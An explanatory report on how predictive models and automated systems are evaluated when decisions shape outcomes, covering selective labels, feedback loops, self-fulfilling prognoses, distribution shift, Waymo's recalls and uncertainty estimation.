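The corrections also need overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of going without the intervention. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no record of how they behave when released, and a model can score them only by extrapolating.

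Two further assumptions get less attention. The first, consistency, is that the outcome recorded for an untreated person is the one they would have had with no intervention. This is doubtful if "no services" sometimes meant a referral to a charity. The second is that treating one person does not affect another. Vaccination violates this assumption because an unvaccinated person is safer among vaccinated neighbours.

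### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

More than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show how much this matters in practice. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) trained a standard model on all the calls and a corrected one on the calls the county had not investigated. Both models predicted whether the hotline would get another referral within six months.

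The county was investigating about half of all calls. At that rate, the standard model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home, while the corrected model would have flagged 73% of such cases for investigation. The standard model's AUROC for predicting removal was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the corrected model's was 0.62.

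An AUROC of 0.62 is still poor, though neither model was built to predict removal. Social workers decide which children to remove, so the comparison also assumes that they are reasonably good at recognising danger. Even so, a model that ranks these children no better than chance is unfit for choosing which calls to ignore.

Ordinary testing would have led to choosing the wrong model. The standard model looked better against the recorded outcomes because the corrected model gave high scores to families whom the county had then successfully helped, and the test counted those scores as mistakes. The two models looked equally good when tested only on uninvestigated calls. The researchers repeated the exercise with artificial data, in which they knew what would have happened to everyone without intervention. The standard model again looked better on the ordinary test, although it was the worse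 model.

The proposed remedy, doubly robust estimation, starts with a prediction of each person's outcome without intervention. It then adjusts the average using the prediction errors among untreated people, weighted as before. The result is valid if either the outcome predictions or the estimated chances of treatment are right, but the method still requires ignorability.

Fairness checks can go wrong in the same way. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where anyone who gets a tutor passes the exam, but only boys attend tutoring because it clashes with girls' sports practice. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because the boys it flags pass if they are tutored. An auditor who adjusted the model to remove this apparent bias would make its predictions less accurate.

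Even a perfect estimate of risk without intervention doesn't show whether the intervention would reduce that risk. Services might cut one family's risk from 50% to 10% and another's from 60% to 55%. Ranking by risk puts the second family first, although the services would help it little. Imai and colleagues make the same point about cash bail, which may prevent a crime by one defendant, make no difference to another and push a third towards reoffending. An agency may still choose to help the neediest first, but it should know how much benefit it gives up by doing so.

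### Outcomes that nobody sees

In child welfare, the agency records some outcome for every family. But a bank has to lend the money to learn whether an applicant repays, and a court has to release a defendant to learn whether the defendant returns for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. He could check a model that was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had lent to the people it would refuse, but he couldn't check a more lenient one, because the company had no repayment records for the additional people it would approve.

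Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applications. A model would also approve 600, including 500 that the officers approved, and 40 of those 500 borrowers defaulted. The officers refused the model's other 100, so nobody knows how many of those borrowers would have defaulted. The default rate among the model's approvals could be anything from 40 in 600 to 140 in 600, or 7% to 23%. More applications handled in the same way would not narrow that range.

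Missing outcomes also distort what a model learns. Loan officers may have lent to a few applicants with terrible credit histories because their business plans were convincing. If most of them repaid, a model that uses only credit histories may rate other applicants with terrible histories as low risk. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained this way estimates the outcome only for people a human had already selected.

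Differences between decision-makers can partly solve this problem. Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Researchers can take the defendants a lenient judge released, have a model choose which of them to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the results. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) cites studies that used this method and found that algorithms can outperform some judges. Researchers cannot use the method to learn about defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

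Where it is safe, a better remedy is to collect the missing outcomes deliberately. The UK benefits department does this with a random sample of low-scoring claims, and a lender could do it by approving a few small loans at random. It would be unethical for a court to release murder suspects for this purpose.

### When the model writes its own record

A model that directs police patrols shapes the records it later learns from, because police discover some crimes only when patrolling nearby. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two areas and one officer. Each day the officer goes to one area, with a probability equal to that area's share of the crimes recorded so far, and any crime the officer discovers there is added to the record.

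Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, and both start with the same number of recorded crimes. Each area has a 50% chance of being visited on the first day, so the chance of adding a crime to its record that day is 5% for A and 5.5% for B. B's record tends to grow a little faster, so B gets more visits, which makes its record grow faster still. The researchers proved that in the long run B gets all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%. If the crime rates are identical, the eventual split depends on the starting records and luck.

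In simulations with data from Oakland, California, a predictive policing model sent all patrols to the area with the most recorded incidents and none to the area with the second most. Splitting patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% to the first area and the rest to the second. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the model's error but did not remove it.

The proposed fix is to discard discovered crimes more often in heavily patrolled areas. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. This is the same idea as weighting untreated families by their chance of being untreated, and in simulations it brought patrols back to roughly the right split. The fix assumes that police discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, which the researchers admit is doubtful. Their results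 come from mathematics and simulation, so they show how a loop can arise but not how often it has happened in real police forces.

### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

Patrol records can mislead even if patrols have no effect on crime. In other settings the prediction changes the outcome itself, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect ruined economic forecasting, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Similarly, a forecast that a road will be busy can turn out wrong because drivers avoid the road.

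*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible when predictions influence the events they predict, so Morgenstern was too pessimistic about accuracy. The paper also proves that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, developers retrain the model on the new records, and it now gives such patients 0%. If 40% of them would in fact survive with ECMO and none without it, forecasts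 of 0% and 40% would both prove accurate, because the forecast determines whether patients get ECMO. The hospital therefore could not choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help, but a hospital that follows its model strictly will have few such patients.

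*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when a model can do harm and still pass its checks. In the main example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

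With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result looks like this.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, but the model's AUROC goes up because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. A manager watching only the AUROC would think the launch had gone well.

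A useful model can also appear inaccurate. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may appear the least accurate, and hospitals may then switch them off.

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But survival would also differ from the prediction if a model had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. Perfect calibration after launch is therefore a sign that the model did not help doctors choose better treatments. Retraining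 can restore calibration, but here it would teach the model to treat 20% survival as normal for these tumours.

These proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so a rise or fall in AUROC will rarely show clearly whether the model improves treatment decisions, which is another reason not to rely on AUROC.

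### Testing the decision instead of the forecast

The alternative is to test whether people fare better when decision-makers have the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which give the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Comparing outcomes before and after a launch is weaker because other things change too. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but Liu and colleagues caution that such tools often arrive alongside wider reforms, which makes the tools' effect hard to isolate.

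A trial can even get round selective labels. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A random half of the cases came with the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation for or against cash bail. Nobody can know how many of the people given cash bail would have offended if released without it. But because the split was random, the number who would offend if released should be about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when researchers compare them:

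change in wrong decisions = 2 × change in released people who offend + change in people given bail

Suppose that, per 1,000 hearings, the score leads to 20 fewer offences by released people and 50 more people given bail. The formula gives −40 + 50, or 10 more wrong decisions. Judges stopped 20 more people who would have offended, but also imposed bail on 30 more who would not have. (This counts both mistakes as equally bad, and the method allows other weights.)

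In the real trial, the score did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. When the goal was to predict missed court dates or violent crime, following the score's recommendations automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed bail on too many people. The trial covered one county and could have missed a small benefit, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the wider research and also found that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

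Results from one place may not carry over to another. In Dane County the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge, while in the Utah trial of the same assessment they were generally more lenient than the judges. Using the same assessment could therefore lead to more detention in one court and more releases in another.

Predicting which students will struggle helps only if someone then does something useful about it. Liu and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A non-randomised study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropouts found little or no benefit.

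Demanding a trial every time raises serious objections. Balcarcel and colleagues say that trials can be expensive, hard to organise and sometimes unethical. They can also take years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed. A result from one hospital may not hold in the next, and a small benefits office could not run a trial for every model update.

The ethical objection to withholding a tool from a control group is strongest when there is already good evidence that the tool prevents serious harm, and much weaker when nobody knows whether it helps. Giving an untested model to every hospital at once is also an experiment on patients, but without a comparison group. In Dane County, a judge made every decision in both halves of the trial, so no defendant's liberty depended on the software alone. When an agency only has the money or staff to introduce a tool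 in a few offices at a time, choosing the order by lottery provides a fair comparison for little extra cost.

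## What happens when a system meets cases unlike those it learned from?

A score that improves decisions in one court or hospital can make them worse in another, because the people, their problems or the available treatments differ. Statisticians call such differences distribution shift and distinguish three kinds.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | A hospital starts admitting older patients, but an 80-year-old faces the same risk as before. |
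| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Flu season arrives and more patients have flu, but the symptoms are the same as in summer. |
| Concept shift | The link between inputs and outcome | A new drug halves the death rate among patients with the same test results. |

Covariate shift usually raises a model's average error when rarer kinds of patient become common, because real models are approximate and tend to fit best where they had the most data. It does not harm a model that is right about every kind of patient. Label shift does not change the AUROC, but it makes the predicted probabilities too high or too low. Concept shift can cause serious errors even in a model that was perfect when its developers finished it. It is also the hardest to notice, because a hospital can see immediately that its patients are older but must wait for enough outcomes to learn that the same test result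 now means a different risk.

If developers know how the mix of patients will change, they can correct for covariate shift by weighting the training data. Each group of patients gets a weight equal to its share at the new hospital divided by its share in the training data. Suppose 20% of the training patients were over 65 and the new hospital expects 50%. Each older patient then counts as 2.5 patients and each younger one as 0.625. But if the training data contain nobody over 65, the formula divides by zero, and any score for an older patient is an extrapolation.

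Shift describes a whole population, while extrapolation describes a single case, and either can happen without the other. If a hospital's patients get older, that is a shift, but the system doesn't have to extrapolate if its training data included plenty of older people. Even if the patient population hasn't changed, the system may have to extrapolate when the hospital admits its first 104-year-old. Extrapolation can be hard to spot because each fact about a person may be ordinary while the combination is new. The training data might include many 20-year-olds and many people with dementia, but no 20-year-old with dementia.

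### A straight line outside its range

Suppose an outcome *y* always equals *x*², and the training data cover values of *x* from 0 to 1. The straight line with the smallest average squared error on those data is *y* = *x* − 1/6.

| *x* | True value | Line's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.83 | −2.17 |
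| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | −6.17 |

Within the training range, from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, the line is never off by more than 1/6, and it accounts for 94% of the variation in *y*. At *x* = 3, its error is 37 times the largest error in that range.

A shift within the range of the training cases does much less damage. If the new cases all fall between 0.9 and 1, the line is too low by 0.12 on average, whereas its errors across all the training cases cancelled out. The error is never more than 1/6, and a developer could find it by checking the training cases at that end.

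No check on cases between 0 and 1 can find the error at *x* = 3. More cases from that range would only bring the fitted line closer to *x* − 1/6 and narrow its confidence interval. An analyst might notice that the line is too high in the middle and too low at both ends, and replace it with the curve *y* = *x*², which fits perfectly. But the same data would also fit if *y* rose as *x*² until it reached 1 and then stayed there. The true value at *x* = 3 would then be 1, and the curve, which gives 9, would do worse than the line. To choose between these two possibilities, the analyst needs either some cases near 3 or knowledge from outside the data, such as a pharmacologist's understanding of why raising a drug's dose above a certain level adds no further benefit.

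The software returns 2.83 in the same format as 0.33, so the format doesn't show that 2.83 is doubtful. Whether a system can learn to mark it as doubtful is a separate question.

### A national score in Cook County

The Public Safety Assessment, the bail score from the Dane County trial, was in use in over half of US states by 2024. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the country. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) cite a journalist's finding that violent reoffending was a tenth as common in Cook County, Illinois, as in those data. They conclude that the tool "fails catastrophically" in some areas.

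If violent offences are ten times rarer in the county using a risk score than in the national data it learned from, a much smaller share of its flags will be correct (a lower positive predictive value). Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of defendants in the national data commit a violent offence, compared with 0.5% in the county, and that in both groups the score flags 60% of those who commit one and 20% of those who don't. About 1 flag in 7 is then correct nationally, but only about 1 in 67 in the county.

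If the base rate is the only thing that differs, the repair is simple. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of the outcome in the new place / odds of the outcome in the training data)

With these figures, a defendant whose risk is 20% based on the national data has a risk of about 2.3% in the county. The correction doesn't change how defendants rank by risk, so the score could still help a judge compare them.

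The gap in base rates therefore shows that national probabilities would badly mislead a Cook County judge, but not that the score ranks people badly there. Part of the gap may not be real, since the county may record violent offences differently, or its judges may already have been detaining the most dangerous defendants, which would make the released ones look safer. "Catastrophically" is too strong for this evidence alone, but a tenfold difference is still large enough that no court should adopt the score before checking it against local cases.

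### Moving a model between hospitals

Medical researchers usually treat a successful test at another hospital as proof that a model will work well elsewhere. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested that belief in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, using data from patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at each of several hospitals to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, then tried each model on the other hospitals' patients.

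The model from Johns Hopkins in Baltimore did well in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the average gap between predicted and observed risk was below 10 percentage points. In Graz, Austria, the gap was nearly 35 points. Researchers who had tested it only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have had successful external validations on two continents and good reason to recommend the model to Graz.

The model did well in the first two tests because those hospitals had similar results to Johns Hopkins. Among patients who had surgery alone, between 22% and 25% were free of recurrence after five years at all three hospitals, compared with 62% in Graz. Graz patients also had one liver tumour on average, compared with nearly three at Johns Hopkins. But the model took the number of tumours into account and its predictions for Graz were still very inaccurate, which suggests concept shift as well as covariate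 shift.

Across all the pairs of hospitals, calibration was worse where the patients and outcomes were less alike. Different relapse rates explain some of this pattern, since a model trained where 78% of patients relapse will usually overestimate the risk where 38% do. The groups were also small, some with little more than 100 patients, so chance must explain part of the variation. Neither point means that one or two good tests are enough.

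Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital should choose the published model whose original patients had the relapse rate closest to its own. For surgery alone, this method always picked the model with the best or second-best calibration. But the hospital first has to know its own relapse rate, which here takes five years of follow-up. Good calibration also did not always make a model useful. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, but it gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%, so using it to choose patients for chemotherapy was hardly better than treating them all.

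The researchers also tried to build a model that would work better on other groups of patients, by weighting the training patients to resemble those in a pooled analysis of earlier studies. The weighting improved average calibration outside the training group for 7 of 10 groups, but barely changed how well the models ranked patients. One would expect this if the weights mainly corrected the overall level of risk.

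#### How much of the loss comes from the model?

Measured performance can fall for several reasons, and only some of them are flaws in the model. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, trained a model on 15,685 people from one US health survey and tested it on nearly 1.3 million from another. Its AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.717, its sensitivity from 76% to 69% and its specificity from 70% to 67%.

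The paper also reports that the positive predictive value fell from 43.8% to 22.3%, which does not quite fit its other figures. Diabetes affected 18.5% of people in the first survey and 13.3% in the second, which implies a fall from about 36% to 24%. Even if the model had worked exactly as well as before, the lower prevalence would have reduced the value to about 28%. Roughly 8 of the 12 points therefore come from label shift, and recalibrating the model would not recover them.

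Some of the remaining errors may come from differences between the surveys rather than between the people surveyed. The first survey used blood tests and people's own reports to decide who had diabetes. The second was a telephone survey that counted only people who said a doctor had diagnosed them, so if the model flagged someone with undiagnosed diabetes, it would be recorded as a false alarm. The surveys also measured exercise so differently that 25% of people counted as physically active in the first and 76% in the second. A model would apply what it learned about "active" people in the first survey to the second, even though the word had a different meaning there. Hospitals have the same problem when a laboratory changes its equipment or a new records system stores an old measurement in different units.

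The model did worst among people aged 60 and over, the age group with the highest risk of diabetes, with an AUROC of 0.607. The researchers compared age groups only in the second survey, so this weakness may have existed before the move.

An overall figure can also exaggerate a problem that affects few patients. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. They trained a model to predict death within 30 days, using four hospitals for training and the fifth for testing, with each hospital serving as the test hospital in turn. They also measured how closely each new patient resembled the training patients.

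At every hospital, the model's error was markedly higher for the unfamiliar patients. In one case it rose slowly as patients became less typical, then jumped for the most unusual tenth. The measure of error was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. This score also rises when deaths are more common, even if the model gives every patient's true risk. Such a model scores 0.029 in a group where everyone has a 3% risk of death, and 0.09 where everyone has a 10% risk. If the unfamiliar patients were also sicker, part of the gap reflects their illness rather than a failure of the model.

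At four of the hospitals, the model performed worse than its original test had suggested. At three of them, the gap shrank or disappeared when the researchers limited the comparison to patients similar to those in the training data. A manager who saw only the overall figure might have scrapped a model that still worked for most patients. At the fourth hospital the gap remained, which points to overfitting or concept shift. The first three hospitals could withhold scores for unusual patients or retrain the model to include them, while the fourth needs to find out why the model predicts poorly even for patients like those in the training data.

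### Waymo and the school buses

Self-driving cars meet unfamiliar situations on public roads, and some of their failures are unusually well documented because US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Its recalls are usually software updates.

In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out, which drivers must stop for because children may be crossing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars were already designed to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August then changed how they predicted what other road users were about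 to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

The fault lay in how one part of the system used another part's prediction, and in which of two goals took priority. It does not look like a failure of extrapolation. The cars detected the bus and stopped or began to stop. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August software release, and school buses had not changed.

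Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a very different failure. The car stopped and sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software handled the doubtful case as one would hope, but the assistant gave it the wrong answer.

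In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether Waymo's software fix for school bus safety violations had worked. The regulator said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported completing the fix (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

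The fix may have prevented many incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after the fix may be much longer than the period before. Suppose the cars passed 10 buses a month for two months, and then 2.5 a month for ten months. That makes 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, although the fix cut the monthly rate by three-quarters. Growth in the fleet would further raise the share of incidents after the fix. The regulator's statement does show that the fix did not end the incidents, but NHTSA has yet to determine whether the later ones came from the original fault, a new one, or further wrong answers from remote staff.

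### Closed lanes, floods and hand signals

Extrapolation more plausibly explains some of Waymo's trouble on freeways. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

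In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. It attributes what happened in the Bay Area to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car that fails to recognise cones in an unusual arrangement may be extrapolating, which is a very different fault from recognising them and driving through anyway because it wrongly ranks another hazard as more dangerous. Waymo left the form's separate space for the cause blank.

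Even a clear failure to recognise a sign does not prove that the model was extrapolating, because models also make mistakes on familiar cases. To settle this, Waymo would have to compare the scenes with its training data. It could also replay each incident on earlier versions of the software. If an older version handled the scene correctly, a later change probably caused the failure, as it did with the school buses.

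Waymo responded with new software that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also gave the fleet better information about planned closures. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California banned them from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles, though it had no final fix. It attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances", in the words of The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering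 its robotaxis*. That would be consistent with the system extrapolating beyond the cases it learned from, but the company has not published the cause. Closed lanes are also probably not very unusual for a fleet of this size, given that it had 11 such incidents in six weeks.

Waymo's second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The cars stopped when an officer signalled but might not stay stopped. Waymo had corrected this before it filed the recall. The cause is not public either, but the cars evidently responded to the signal, so this resembles the school-bus fault more than a failure to recognise something new.

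An earlier recall of Waymo cars over flooded roads is the clearest case of a car detecting a hazard and responding wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. Training on more pictures of floods would not necessarily fix that. As a temporary measure, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could drive, according to NHTSA.

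Keeping self-driving cars out of bad weather and off freeways is a crude remedy, but it works even when no one knows the cause of their failures. A hospital can similarly refuse to score patients older than any in the training data. The operator must be able to check in advance whether a case falls outside the limit, which is easier with a freeway or a patient's age than with an oddly placed row of cones.

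### Rare failures and the average crash rate

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. When the company announced the school-bus recall, it also claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on which human drivers it chose for comparison. A fair comparison needs similar roads, cities and times of day, and the same way of counting crashes for both. But a modest flaw in the comparison would not turn a 95% reduction into an increase.

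The recalls are consistent with the claim, because an average over all driving can hide poor performance in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles and Waymo's cars have 1. If the cars then drive another 10,000 miles through lanes closed for construction, and crash there 50 times as often as a person does on ordinary roads, that adds only 0.1 of a crash. The reduction falls from 95% to about 94.5%, even though road workers in those zones would face nearly all the extra danger.

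Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, but 11 incidents are weak evidence of safety. If they were independent, this record would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident.

Human drivers break these rules too, as the five other vehicles in Austin show, and before deciding on the recall, Waymo looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. But one driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it. Every Waymo with the same software has the same weakness, which is how seven cars could enter the same kind of closed lane in a single day. The shared software also lets the company correct thousands of cars within two weeks, if it has found the right fault.

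The crash figures support letting the cars keep driving where they have driven safely for millions of miles, but not letting them into closed freeway lanes, where they have failed repeatedly, even after a fix. California's order made roughly this distinction by banning Waymo from freeways while allowing it to keep operating on city streets.

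## Can a system tell when its own output should not be trusted?

A ban on freeway driving by self-driving cars is easy to enforce because every freeway is on the map. Most doubtful cases are not marked in advance, so developers try to build systems that estimate how uncertain each output is. A hospital could then act on the scores with low estimated uncertainty and send the rest to a doctor.

The same probability can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model gives two patients a 50% risk of relapse. For the first, it learned from the records of 10,000 similar patients, half of whom relapsed. The true rate for such patients is almost certainly between 49% and 51%, so the only real doubt is whether this patient will relapse. For the second, the model had records of only four similar patients, two of whom relapsed, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 7% to 93%.

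The uncertainty about the first patient comes from noisy outcomes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls this data uncertainty. The prediction for the second patient also has model uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. More records would reduce model uncertainty, but to reduce data uncertainty the hospital would need a new kind of information, such as a better blood test.

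Developers can estimate the two by training several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and checking whether they agree. If five models all give a patient 50%, the doubt comes from noisy outcomes. If they give 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the data have not settled the answer. With *p* for each model's probability and *p̄* for their average, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

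*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The first part is data uncertainty and the second is model uncertainty. The total is 0.25 for both patients. When the models agree, all of it is data uncertainty, but when they disagree, about 0.13 is data uncertainty and 0.12 is model uncertainty.

Agreement between models is only weak evidence that they are right, because models built in the same way can share a mistake. Barreñada and colleagues' ovarian tumour models, for example, agreed much more closely when they were built using the same method.

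### Why confidence can rise where data run out

Logistic regression provides a simple example of the problem. Suppose a model with one input, *x*, was trained only on values from 0 to 1 and learned the total *z* = 4*x* − 2.

| *x* | *z* | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 10 | 99.995% |

The model's confidence is highest at *x* = 3, where it has no data. Its probability depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between yes and no, and a case can be far from that boundary simply because it is far from all the data.

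Many neural networks also tend to become overconfident far from their training data, even though they can bend. These networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network is a patchwork of flat pieces, and the outermost pieces go on forever. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that if you keep multiplying an input by ever larger numbers, a single linear formula eventually describes the whole network. The gap between the scores for two answers then usually grows with distance, as *z* does in the table, and the confidence approaches 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this almost always happens.

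One repair, by Hein and colleagues, trains image classifiers to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data, and the classifiers still perform as well on ordinary images. Another, in the 2023 paper, adds an extra class to the network, roughly "none of these", and the paper proves that this stops confidence in the real classes from rising without limit. Both repairs address inputs very different from the training data, which Valdenegro-Toro considers the easy kind to detect. A hospital is more likely to see a patient who differs only slightly from those in its records.

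### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities using cases with known outcomes that were held out from training. The developer groups these cases by predicted probability, calculates how often the outcome occurred in each group, and fits a formula that converts predicted probabilities into observed frequencies. The usual measure of success is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by group size.

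The common methods for recalibrating a model's confidence differ mainly in the formula they use. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's scores. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, *z*, by a single number, *T*. If a model is right only 75% of the time when it gives 90%, setting *T* to 2 corrects the error by halving *z* from 2.2 to 1.1, which corresponds to 75%. Because the same *T* applies to every prediction, this also lowers 99% to 91%.

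The recalibration formula uses only the score. If it lowers 90% to 75%, it does so for both a typical patient and a very unusual one. Recalibration can therefore make scores accurate on average across a group without showing which patient's score to doubt.

Recalibration also works only as long as the cases stay similar. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to identify chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. Isotonic regression cut one model's calibration error from 0.345 to 0.022, but Platt scaling made another's ten times worse, so the choice of method needs checking too. On 97 patients in Boston, the recalibrated models had calibration errors between 0.68 and 0.76 and ranked patients about as well as guessing.

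This was a deliberately harsh test. The disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients but 23.7% of those in Boston, and the Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from India. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary move between hospitals. Milder changes also do harm. In image tests that Valdenegro-Toro reproduced, calibration error grew as the pictures became more corrupted, whichever uncertainty method the network used, although ensembles performed best.

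### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to check whether a case resembles the training data. The software gives each case a score for unfamiliarity and withholds the output if the score exceeds a threshold. The score might be the model's lack of confidence, the distance to the nearest training cases, or how unusual the activity inside the network is. Developers could instead train a second model on examples of unfamiliar cases, but Valdenegro-Toro advises against this unless they know what will turn up, because a case can be unfamiliar in endless ways.

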